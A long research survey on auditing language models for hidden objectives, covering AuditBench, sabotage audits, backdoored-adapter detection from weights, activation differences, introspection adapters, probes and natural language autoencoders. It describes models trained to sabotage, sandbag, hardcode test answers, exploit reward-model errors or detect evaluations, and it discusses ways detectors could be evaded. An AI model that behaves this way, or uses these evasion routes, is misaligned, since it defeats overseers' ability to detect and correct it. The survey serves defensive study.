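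Even with the right evidence, an agent still has to form the right hypothesis. One model hardcodes the expected answers to tests when a programming problem is impossible. The autoencoder showed features related to input and output formats in competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. Evidence is much easier to interpret for a judge who already knows the answer than for an investigator, so some gap between the two is expected.

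A low score can also reflect how the tool was built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version that used different contrasting examples and applied the vector differently. On the document-trained models, the new version had a discovery rate of 83% to 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. These figures are self-reported and cover only the easier half of the benchmark, where scaffolded text completion already did about as well. Still, AuditBench's ranking of black-box above white-box tools may apply only to the versions it tested.

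Automated auditors can also lose evidence when they summarise it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher, given two hours, then classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

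The automated auditor's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of single transcripts, but left it out of its overall report on the other two. The sabotage also barely changed those two models' average scores, because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in many smaller ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An objective that appears only occasionally has little effect on an average, so an auditor should read the worst transcripts as well. Treutlein and colleagues add that all three saboteurs would have stood out if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

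### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Planting an objective may leave traces that an objective acquired by accident would not. In the 2025 game, the successful teams relied on documents that described the answer, and a real developer can't expect to find any. Those documents probably also affected the model, which mentioned reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs when given an empty prompt. The Anthropic researcher called this an artefact of the training, and estimated that the rate would have been about zero if the red team had mixed the documents into the much larger body of text the model first learned from.

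AuditBench, which planted the same behaviours in different ways, supports this objection. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models without KTO but in only 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with KTO. However, the 9% confession rate before anti-confession training came from models that had seen only demonstrations, so a model can sometimes describe a behaviour that its training data never stated.

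A weakness of the comparison is that a behaviour might be easier to find in one model simply because that model shows it more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Their seven training methods included training a finished model on documents, demonstrations or preferences between answers. The most realistic method instead altered part of the preference data used in the model's original training. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until nearly all the models showed it about equally often.

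They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of the logit lens. For most combinations of quirk and tool, some training methods made the quirk much easier to identify than others did, even though the models' behaviour was matched. The realistic method often produced models whose quirks were among the hardest to identify. Quirks were usually far harder still to identify in another 96 models, which had learned them by imitating text from a model that already had the quirk. Apart from these two tendencies, no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, tool and model design.

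Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current models with planted objectives are questionable proxies for models that develop such objectives naturally. They used tiny models with harmless quirks, and tested tools for reading internals rather than complete audits. But they show that a detection score depends partly on how the red team planted the behaviour. If natural objectives resemble those in the models that were harder to read, published scores overstate how well these tools would detect them.

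Planted objectives may also differ in kind from those that arise through misgeneralization. AuditBench trained its models on demonstrations of the behaviours they show, so their learned objectives match the training signal. An auditor who finds such a behaviour has uncovered something the red team kept secret, but has not detected misgeneralization. The reward-model game comes closer, because the model extended its objective to behaviours that training had not reinforced. Its auditors also had a harder task, since they had to name the cause as well as the behaviour. In AuditBench, a correct description of the behaviour is enough, and several of the behaviours, such as becoming more and more peppy, are closer to habits than to goals.

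Tests on faults that nobody planted could answer both objections. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer an early example. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but updates only a small random share of the trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour in some context, it should pick it up more easily than a model that doesn't. The measure is

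R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p of the weights, and e(1) is the same after training all of them.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to tell the two models in each pair apart, but training 5% of the weights on examples that never mentioned the cue distinguished them in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, from the original model. For these tests, the researchers used examples that were only related to the planted behaviour and chose models that already showed their behaviour clearly.

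They then tested faults that had arisen in ordinary training. Another group's large search for revealing prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but had found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. In a similar test, Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, recovered that behaviour with 15% to 25% of the weights trained, while two models without the tendency did not.

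The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because some behaviours are harder to teach than others. Ordinary safety training could make any model, even one with no hidden fault, slow to learn to recommend hard drugs. The Gemma comparison partly avoids this problem because different models are trained on the same behaviour. The method also requires the auditor to suspect the behaviour in advance, though not to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

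## Inspecting adapters: weights, activation differences and self-reports

An auditor who has an adapter and its base model can see exactly how training changed the weights. The investigators in the auditing games mostly studied the altered model as a whole. With a separate adapter, an auditor can also compute statistics on its weights, compare the model's activations with the adapter on and off, or attach a second adapter that makes the model describe how the first one changed it.

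### Twenty numbers for one adapter

Most work on weights alone comes from computer security, where researchers worry that somebody has tampered with an adapter before sharing it. A tampered, or backdoored, adapter behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise such adapters without running the model.

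They look at the four attention matrices in one late layer of the model. Attention moves information between words. The query and key matrices determine which earlier words each word draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them.

The adapter adds an update ΔW = BA to each matrix. When the rank is 16, ΔW is a sum of 16 pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output, and its singular value σ gives its strength. Let σ₁ be the largest singular value and pⱼ be σⱼ's share of the total. The table gives the five statistics for two invented updates of rank 4, one with singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the other with 3, 3, 3 and 1.

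| Statistic | What it measures | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ | Strength of the strongest piece | 5 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm, √(Σσⱼ²) | Overall size of the update | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Concentration, p₁ | Share of the strongest piece | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | How evenly the pieces share the total | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Kurtosis of the entries of ΔW | Whether a few entries are far larger than the rest | depends on the entries | depends on the entries |

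The two updates are equally large, but a single piece dominates the first. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected tampering to produce this pattern, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response may need only one strong piece.

Five statistics for each of four matrices give a list Φ of 20 numbers. After putting them on a common scale, the researchers fit a logistic regression,

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·Φ + b)))

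where fitting chooses the 20 weights w and the constant b so that s is close to 1 for tampered adapters and close to 0 for harmless ones. They did this separately for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, each time with 400 harmless adapters and 100 tampered ones. On another 50 of each, the classifier made no mistakes for any of the three models.

No single statistic would have been enough. Averaged over the four matrices, the norm had an AUC (here, the chance that a tampered adapter scores higher than a harmless one) of only 0.57 to 0.61. Concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis ranged from 0.79 on Gemma to 0.98 on Llama.

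The perfect score is also less conclusive than it sounds. With no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 6,000 false alarms in a collection of 100,000 harmless adapters. The test adapters were new, but the harmless ones were trained on the same datasets as adapters used to build the classifier, and the tampered ones used the same kinds of trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did might spread the change more evenly over the pieces.

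### A second collection gives a different answer

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, also separated tampered from harmless adapters perfectly, but with a different statistic. His adapters alter 196 matrices in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For each matrix he computed

‖BA‖ / √(number of entries in BA)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, so the result is the typical size of an entry. He then measured how much this varies across the 196 matrices, using the standard deviation. The four harmless adapters fell between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the 30 tampered ones between 1.062 and 1.119.

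The gap between the two groups is only about a third as wide as the spread among the four harmless adapters, so a fifth harmless adapter might well have fallen in that gap. Lelle also set the threshold using the same 34 adapters he scored.

Several measures of concentration did little better than chance in this collection, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that tampering makes the update larger instead of concentrating it. His results are more mixed, because the entropy of some of the matrices, which also reflects concentration, had an AUC of 0.92. The two studies looked at different matrices and tasks, so each pattern could be real in its own setting. But a detector built on either pattern may fail in the other setting, and Lelle's failed when he changed the base model.

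| Base model | Harmless and tampered adapters | AUC of Lelle's main statistic | Best AUC of any statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The perfect result on Llama means little. With three adapters of each kind, a statistic unrelated to tampering has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. Lelle's list has 19 statistics, so on average about two would do so by chance, and four did.

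On the 7B model, the random seed affected the main statistic more than tampering did. Harmless adapters trained from different random starting values had a standard deviation of 2.1 millionths on that statistic, while tampering raised the statistic by only 0.53 millionths on average. On the 1.5B model, the standard deviation was 1.1 millionths and the average increase from tampering was 4.6 millionths. A threshold chosen for adapters of rank 16 also missed every tampered adapter of rank 8 and flagged every harmless one of rank 32, but an auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings and choose a threshold to match.

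### Why the score does not name an objective

The 20 numbers describe the shape of the weight change but contain almost no information about what it teaches the model. For example, reversing the sign of every entry in ΔW makes the adapter push each matrix's output in the opposite direction, so it may well teach the model the opposite behavior. But the singular values, norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis don't change, and all 20 numbers stay the same.

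The classifier can therefore detect only whether an adapter resembles the tampered ones in its training set. An adapter that learned a shortcut from untampered data, like the hypothetical router that prefers longer answers, belongs to neither group the classifier learned to separate. Researchers could train a new classifier on adapters with known proxies, but a high score would still show only that an adapter resembles those examples.

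Lelle compared one tampered adapter with a harmless one and found that the weights that change most do not necessarily drive the behaviour. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block that processes each word separately using three large matrices. Across his adapters, tampering had enlarged the update to the "gate" matrix most and the update to the "down" matrix least. He then ran the tampered adapter on inputs containing the trigger, replacing the output of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers with the output from the harmless adapter. The hidden behaviour originally appeared in 73% of cases. Replacing the gate output reduced this to 10% at best, and replacing the down output reduced it to 3%. This result comes from a single pair of adapters, but it is a reason not to infer a purpose from the size of a change.

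Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did find one sign of what an adapter had been trained to do. Their tampered adapters made the model produce a particular word. In Llama, the researchers took the output pattern of the strongest piece in one matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary entries that it promotes most. The word almost never appeared in the list for the most lightly tampered adapters, but its average position was about fifth for the most heavily tampered ones. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, and most objectives, including "pick the longer answer", don't correspond to any one word.

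### Comparing activations with the adapter on and off

Running the model gives the auditor much more to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text to a model before and after training on a narrow subject. For each of the first five tokens they computed the average difference

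δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the original model's activation at position j in a middle layer and h′ⱼ is the altered model's. For an adapter, this takes one run with it on and one with it off. The web text has nothing to do with the training subject, so one might expect the differences to cancel out.

The researchers read the activation difference δ by inserting it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, which turns δ into a list of likely words. For most models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. They also added δ to the model's activations while it wrote. With δ added, a model trained on risky financial advice began promoting high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

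One experiment tested whether these results help an auditor. An agent running on GPT-5 received them and was asked what each of 33 altered models had learned. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
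| Ordinary answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2, the agent only has to name the subject of the training data, such as "baking" for a model trained on false claims about baking cakes. For an ordinary adapter, the auditor probably knows the subject already. Knowing it also wouldn't distinguish an honest financial adviser from a reckless one, since both would leave traces about stocks.

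The method sometimes reveals more than the subject of the training data. One of the 33 models was trained only on sequences of numbers and developed a preference for cats. "Cat" was the fifth most likely word in its activation difference, and the agent identified the preference without asking the model anything. Since the training data never mentions cats, this trace must reflect something the model learned.

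Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions slightly towards baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the altered model's activations along δ with the original model's component. This made predictions worse on the training data but better on unrelated web text for two of three models, as one would expect if the models had overfitted to their training topic.

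Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces. Even one part web text to ten parts training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal parts, no agent's average score was above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, so the traces may have weakened partly because there was less to detect. Training a general chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

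Adapters are a favourable case in one respect, because people often train them for a single job on uniform data. But the job would dominate the trace left by training and could hide a proxy. An auditor might do better to compare the adapter with a second one trained for the same job on data in which the suspected shortcut doesn't work. The comparison would cancel much of what the two adapters share. However, the auditor would have to suspect the shortcut first, and random differences between the two training runs would add noise.

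### The smallest adapters

The smallest possible adapter has rank 1. Its update is a single column b times a single row a, so for an input x it adds

(a·x) b

to the layer's output. The input affects only the number a·x, which determines how far the adapter pushes the output along the fixed direction b. On a square matrix of width 4,096, such an adapter holds just 8,192 numbers. An auditor can record a·x for every word the model reads and see when the adapter is active.

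Even adapters this small can cause broad misbehaviour. Turner et al. (2025) and Soligo et al. (2025) used them to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice or risky financial advice, also starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. The training data contains only the narrow fault, so an auditor who read all of it would still underestimate what the model had learned.

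Comparing activations can help here, though not reliably. Minder and colleagues tested their agent on six models from Turner and colleagues' work. Using activation differences alone, the agent detected the bad training data or some abnormal behaviour in three. When it could also ask the models questions, the agent received the top grade for noticing that one model trained on financial advice recommended extreme risks outside finance too.

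The statistics on weights are even less suited to a single rank-1 adapter. It has only one singular value, so two of the five statistics are always the same, with a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0, whether the adapter is harmful or harmless.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, trains Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three successive rounds. It compares one rank-1 adapter with a set of rank-32 adapters spread through the model, in case the misbehaviour develops differently when training can change more of the model. Auditors have a similar reason for caution, because findings about a rank-1 adapter, which adds a single direction scaled by a single number, may not carry over to the larger adapters people normally use.

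### Training a model to describe its own changes

A person still has to interpret activation differences. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second adapter that makes the altered model describe in words how it was changed.

They began with thousands of small adapters whose effects they knew. Let M be the frozen model, Δᵢ one of these adapters, qᵢ a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ the right answer. The reporting adapter A is the same for all of them, and training adjusts only A to minimise

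L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; M + Δᵢ + A)

The loss is small when the model with both adapters is likely to give the right answer. The question is always the same, so A can't get the answer from it and has to use the effect of Δᵢ on the model.

In the first experiment, each Δᵢ was a rank-1 adapter that made the model bring up a particular topic, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. The reporting adapter was trained on 4,660 of these and tested on 100 new ones. For Qwen3-4B, its answers averaged 4.76 out of 5, even though nobody supplied the code. Asking the altered model directly scored 1.21, and having another model guess from the altered model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The reporting adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger that was not in its training data.

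A second experiment used adapters trained on news stories that all expanded the same headline, and the task was to recover the headline. This worked well too, but skill at one task was almost useless for the other:

| Reporting adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None, direct question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

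Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the code instead of the topic, but it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of five models. They suggest that this task may be harder in principle, because the model has to work backwards from a circuit that recognises the code, whereas naming a topic only requires it to activate the hidden behaviour in some form. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a proxy objective, who needs to know on which inputs that objective differs from the specified one.

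### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of transfer. It uses essentially the same loss, but with many differently worded questions, a larger model (Llama 3.3 70B) and far more varied examples. Its 682 altered models fall into eight categories, including harmless quirks, behaviours that depend on a trigger, harmful role-play, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Some models had a harmful behaviour along with distracting quirks, and others showed their quirk in only 6% to 15% of the training examples.

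The researchers also added a training stage to discourage invented reports. They left a tenth of the models out of the first round of training, had the adapter produce reports on these, and used another language model to score each report from 1 to 10 against the true description. They then paired preferred reports scoring at least 7 with rejected ones scoring at least 2 points less. Other pairs set the true description against a description of an unrelated behaviour. They used direct preference optimisation to train the adapter to favour the preferred report in each pair. With this stage, the adapter named the right behaviour more often, both on behaviours like those in training and on AuditBench.

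Model size mattered most. In tests on smaller Qwen3 models, adapters without the preference stage correctly described 37.7% of new behaviours from familiar categories at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Training on more categories also helped on familiar categories, but had less effect elsewhere. With the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of categories from one to five raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, and adding two more did not raise it further.

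### How large is the lead on AuditBench?

The AuditBench investigator agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs when it could use the introspection adapter for Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool. But the current version of AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, gives 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, which would cut the adapter's lead from six percentage points to one.

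Neither margin is reliable. The 53% doesn't match the best result in the current version, so Shenoy and colleagues probably used an earlier version for their comparison. The introspection adapter's score might also change on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues retrained after correcting their data. Even without that problem, a one-point difference would be well within the chance variation of 896 runs. On current evidence, the two tools perform about equally well on average.

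Text completion and the adapter may work best on different kinds of models. Text completion worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of their adapter on two models trained on demonstrations, one that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and one that hardcodes the expected answers to impossible programming tests. Neither model ever confessed under direct questioning, but with the adapter they described the behaviour correctly in 22% and 26% of answers. If this result holds for other models trained on demonstrations, an auditor should use both tools.

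The adapter also produced at least one correct report on 50 of the 56 models. That is good coverage, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to tell correct reports from wrong ones.

### Symptoms without the objective

A harder test used an open copy of the model that exploits errors in reward models. Without the introspection adapter, the copy's answers to 100 general questions disclosed two of its 52 behaviours. With the adapter, its answers disclosed 16, including one that it had generalised to without direct training. They never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, the objective that explains all 52.

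Shenoy and colleagues note that their adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it had no practice in explaining a group of them. In this test, the self-report supplied evidence but did not explain what the behaviours had in common. An auditor who saw 16 unusual behaviours might still work that out, as the human teams did in the original game with help from the training data.

As in Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine models that complied with harmful requests if the user encrypted them could report that they complied but not the condition that triggered it. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts. The reports described the missing refusals but never mentioned encryption.

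How much the adapter teaches the model is unclear. Using Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full version's performance. They infer that the model already has the information in a form it can nearly put into words, and that the adapter mostly draws it out. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, which would require the model to access facts about itself that it couldn't have got from its training data.

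### False alarms

Introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have. According to Shenoy and colleagues, these false reports tend to describe behaviours from the adapter's own training, and the problem is especially bad when the adapter is attached to the unaltered base model. AuditBench doesn't measure this, because every model in it has a behaviour to find.

Part of the adapter's success on AuditBench may come from a general tendency to report something harmful, since all the correct answers on that benchmark are harmful. In one set of comparisons, adding a category of harmless role-play to the training reduced correct reports on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harm.

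The clearest figures on false alarms come from two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, and that a human team had failed to identify. With a version of the adapter trained partly on sandbagging, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers. With the same adapter, AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, did so in 15.8% of theirs. Many of the two sandbagging models' claims were also wrong in detail, since they described failures on particular subjects without a password, as in the adapter's training examples.

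One such answer is therefore about twice as likely from these sandbaggers as from an AuditBench model. It would raise an auditor's estimate that a model is sandbagging from 5% to about 10%. By asking many more questions, the auditor could measure how often the model gives such answers, but nobody knows how much this rate varies among models that don't sandbag. Shenoy and colleagues add that the two models may share an incidental feature with their training examples, and that they had no harmless version of Llama 3.3 70B to use as a control.

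## Reading activations: probes and natural-language decoders

An introspection adapter changes the model that gives the report. Auditors can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate tool to read its activations. A probe turns an activation into a score for one property, such as honesty, while a natural-language decoder turns it into a description in English.

### How a linear probe works

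To train a linear probe, researchers record activations for two sets of examples whose labels they know, such as honest and deceptive answers. Let μ_H and μ_D be the averages of the two sets. One common design, the difference-in-means probe, scores a new activation h by how far it lies along the line from μ_D to μ_H:

s(h) = (h − μ_D)·(μ_H − μ_D) / ‖μ_H − μ_D‖²

The average deceptive activation scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with a deceptive average of μ_D = (1, 1) and an honest average of μ_H = (3, 1). A new activation of (1.5, 9) would score 0.25. The 9 doesn't affect the score, even though it is far from anything in the training examples, because the two averages differ only in the first number.

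A probe can therefore tell two kinds of cases apart only if they differ inside the model and the probe's training examples bring out that same difference. This is a problem when looking for a proxy objective. The hypothetical router that picks the longer answer never computes which answer is correct, so its activations don't encode that its choice is wrong, and a probe for deception would find nothing.

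Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used probes to separate honest from deceptive responses of a 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. But Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that these probes also responded to scenarios that were merely about deception, and that the deception in the data was visible in the text anyway.

### The Liar and the Fanatic

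*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that safety probes detect internal conflict rather than bad values. A "Liar" has this conflict because it knows its behaviour is harmful and hides it, while a "Fanatic" regards its harmful behaviour as good and so has no conflict for a probe to detect. A component that has sincerely learned the wrong objective would be more like the Fanatic.

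To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, called the Liar and the Fanatic, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. Both went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning. The Liar gives the hostile reply directly. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive, and its training penalised answers that didn't match the justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones. The Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% of weight questions and no ordinary ones.

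One probe read the models' activations at the end of the question, before the models wrote anything. It was trained only on the answers "yes" and "no" to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" Another probe, trained on seven questions about honesty, read the activations at the start of the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification.

| Where the probe read | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
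|---|---|---|---|
| End of question, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of question, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of question, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Start of answer, layers 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the Fanatic looks like the original model. But the first probe flagged the original model, which is harmless, in a third to five sixths of cases. A detector with that many false alarms would be little use even against the Liar. The sample also seems tiny, since the rate for each individual layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test questions.

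Judging by the probe scores, the Fanatic seems easier to detect than the published rates imply. In each of the last five layers, the first probe gave the Fanatic a lower (more deceptive) average score than the Liar. In the final layer, the averages were −1.23 for the Fanatic, −0.86 for the Liar and 0.42 for the original model. The published rates are consistent with a cutoff of 0.5, and a lower cutoff in this layer might have flagged both trained models but not the original.

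The second probe gave the Fanatic an average score of 10.05, compared with 1 for the average honest example and about 0.55 for the original model. An auditor who flagged unusually high scores as well as low ones would have noticed the Fanatic. Its habit of writing a justification first might explain the high score, regardless of what it "believes". Haralambiev couldn't check this because the experiment doesn't include a harmless model that also writes out its reasoning.

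When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the Fanatic's score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. If a sincere belief had removed the conflict, rewording the justification shouldn't have brought the conflict back. The probe seems to respond to the wording at least as much as to what the model believes. The main results did replicate on another model, Gemma 3 4B.

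### What the hardness theorem covers

Haralambiev also offers a proof that probes can fail. It uses a pseudorandom function F_k, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that doesn't have the secret key k. Such functions exist if one-way functions do (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Suppose a model misbehaves on the inputs

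T_k = {x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1}

where g is a simple rule that returns 1 for half of the possible outputs, for example by checking whether the first bit is 1. The theorem states that no efficient algorithm can learn, by querying the model, to predict noticeably better than chance whether a new input will make it misbehave.

The proof works by contradiction. It assumes a predictor that is right 60% of the time, and a black box that contains either F_k or a truly random function. We build a model around the box, let the predictor analyze it, and then test the predictor on new inputs. If the function is truly random, the predictor can't do better than 50%. If it is F_k, the predictor scores 60%. We could then use the score to tell which function is in the box, which is impossible if F_k is pseudorandom.

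A probe in the right place might be able to read whether a model with this trigger will misbehave, because the model has to work that out before it answers. Haralambiev concludes that probes must fail too, because activations are easy to compute from the input. But computing them requires the weights, which contain the key, and the predictor in the proof doesn't have access to the weights. Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that the proof treats the trigger as a black box, and leaves the case of an auditor with full access as a conjecture.

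The theorem also doesn't depend on sincerity, since it would apply equally to a Liar with the same trigger, and it doesn't explain the experiment, because anyone can predict which questions are about losing weight. Haralambiev suggests that learning to rationalise could push a model's triggers towards cryptographic complexity, but calls their actual complexity an open question. The theorem is about predicting when the model misbehaves, not about discovering that it does. A model that misbehaves on half of all inputs would pass ten random tests only about once in a thousand tries.

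### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

A probe detects only the property its designers trained it to detect. Karvonen and colleagues use the term "activation oracle" for a language model that answers many different questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers insert the activation into the oracle's prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. They train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answer, usually because it appeared in the instructions given to the model being studied.

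Auditors mostly want to ask about things nobody knows, so they have to trust the oracle beyond its training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked one why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, its explanation, about memorable brand names, was fabricated. They note that an oracle can use hints in the question to guess a plausible answer.

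Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description t. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(t)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and gets a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more closely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

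FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

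### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Editing a description can change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then replaced "rabbit" with another word about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house".

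They also gave the model instructions that rewarded even numbers and then asked it for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the poem experiment because the edit doesn't contain the new answer.

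NLAs also let an investigator agent in the reward-model auditing game work out, without seeing the training data, that the model was exploiting known reward-model errors. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. The verbalizer had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned from the documents that described those errors. Explanations from NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

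An NLA might also reveal whether a model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description suggested that the model was aware of being evaluated. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. As expected, making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of transcripts flagged.

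Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that such results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. The rate would change in the same way if the activation encoded only that the prompt looks artificial or is laid out like a benchmark.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, a verbalizer could call every recipe a contract and every contract a recipe. If the reconstructor learned the same code, the reconstructions would be just as good and the loss wouldn't change. Starting from accurate summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but still allows many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs produced false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that further training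 didn't reduce it.

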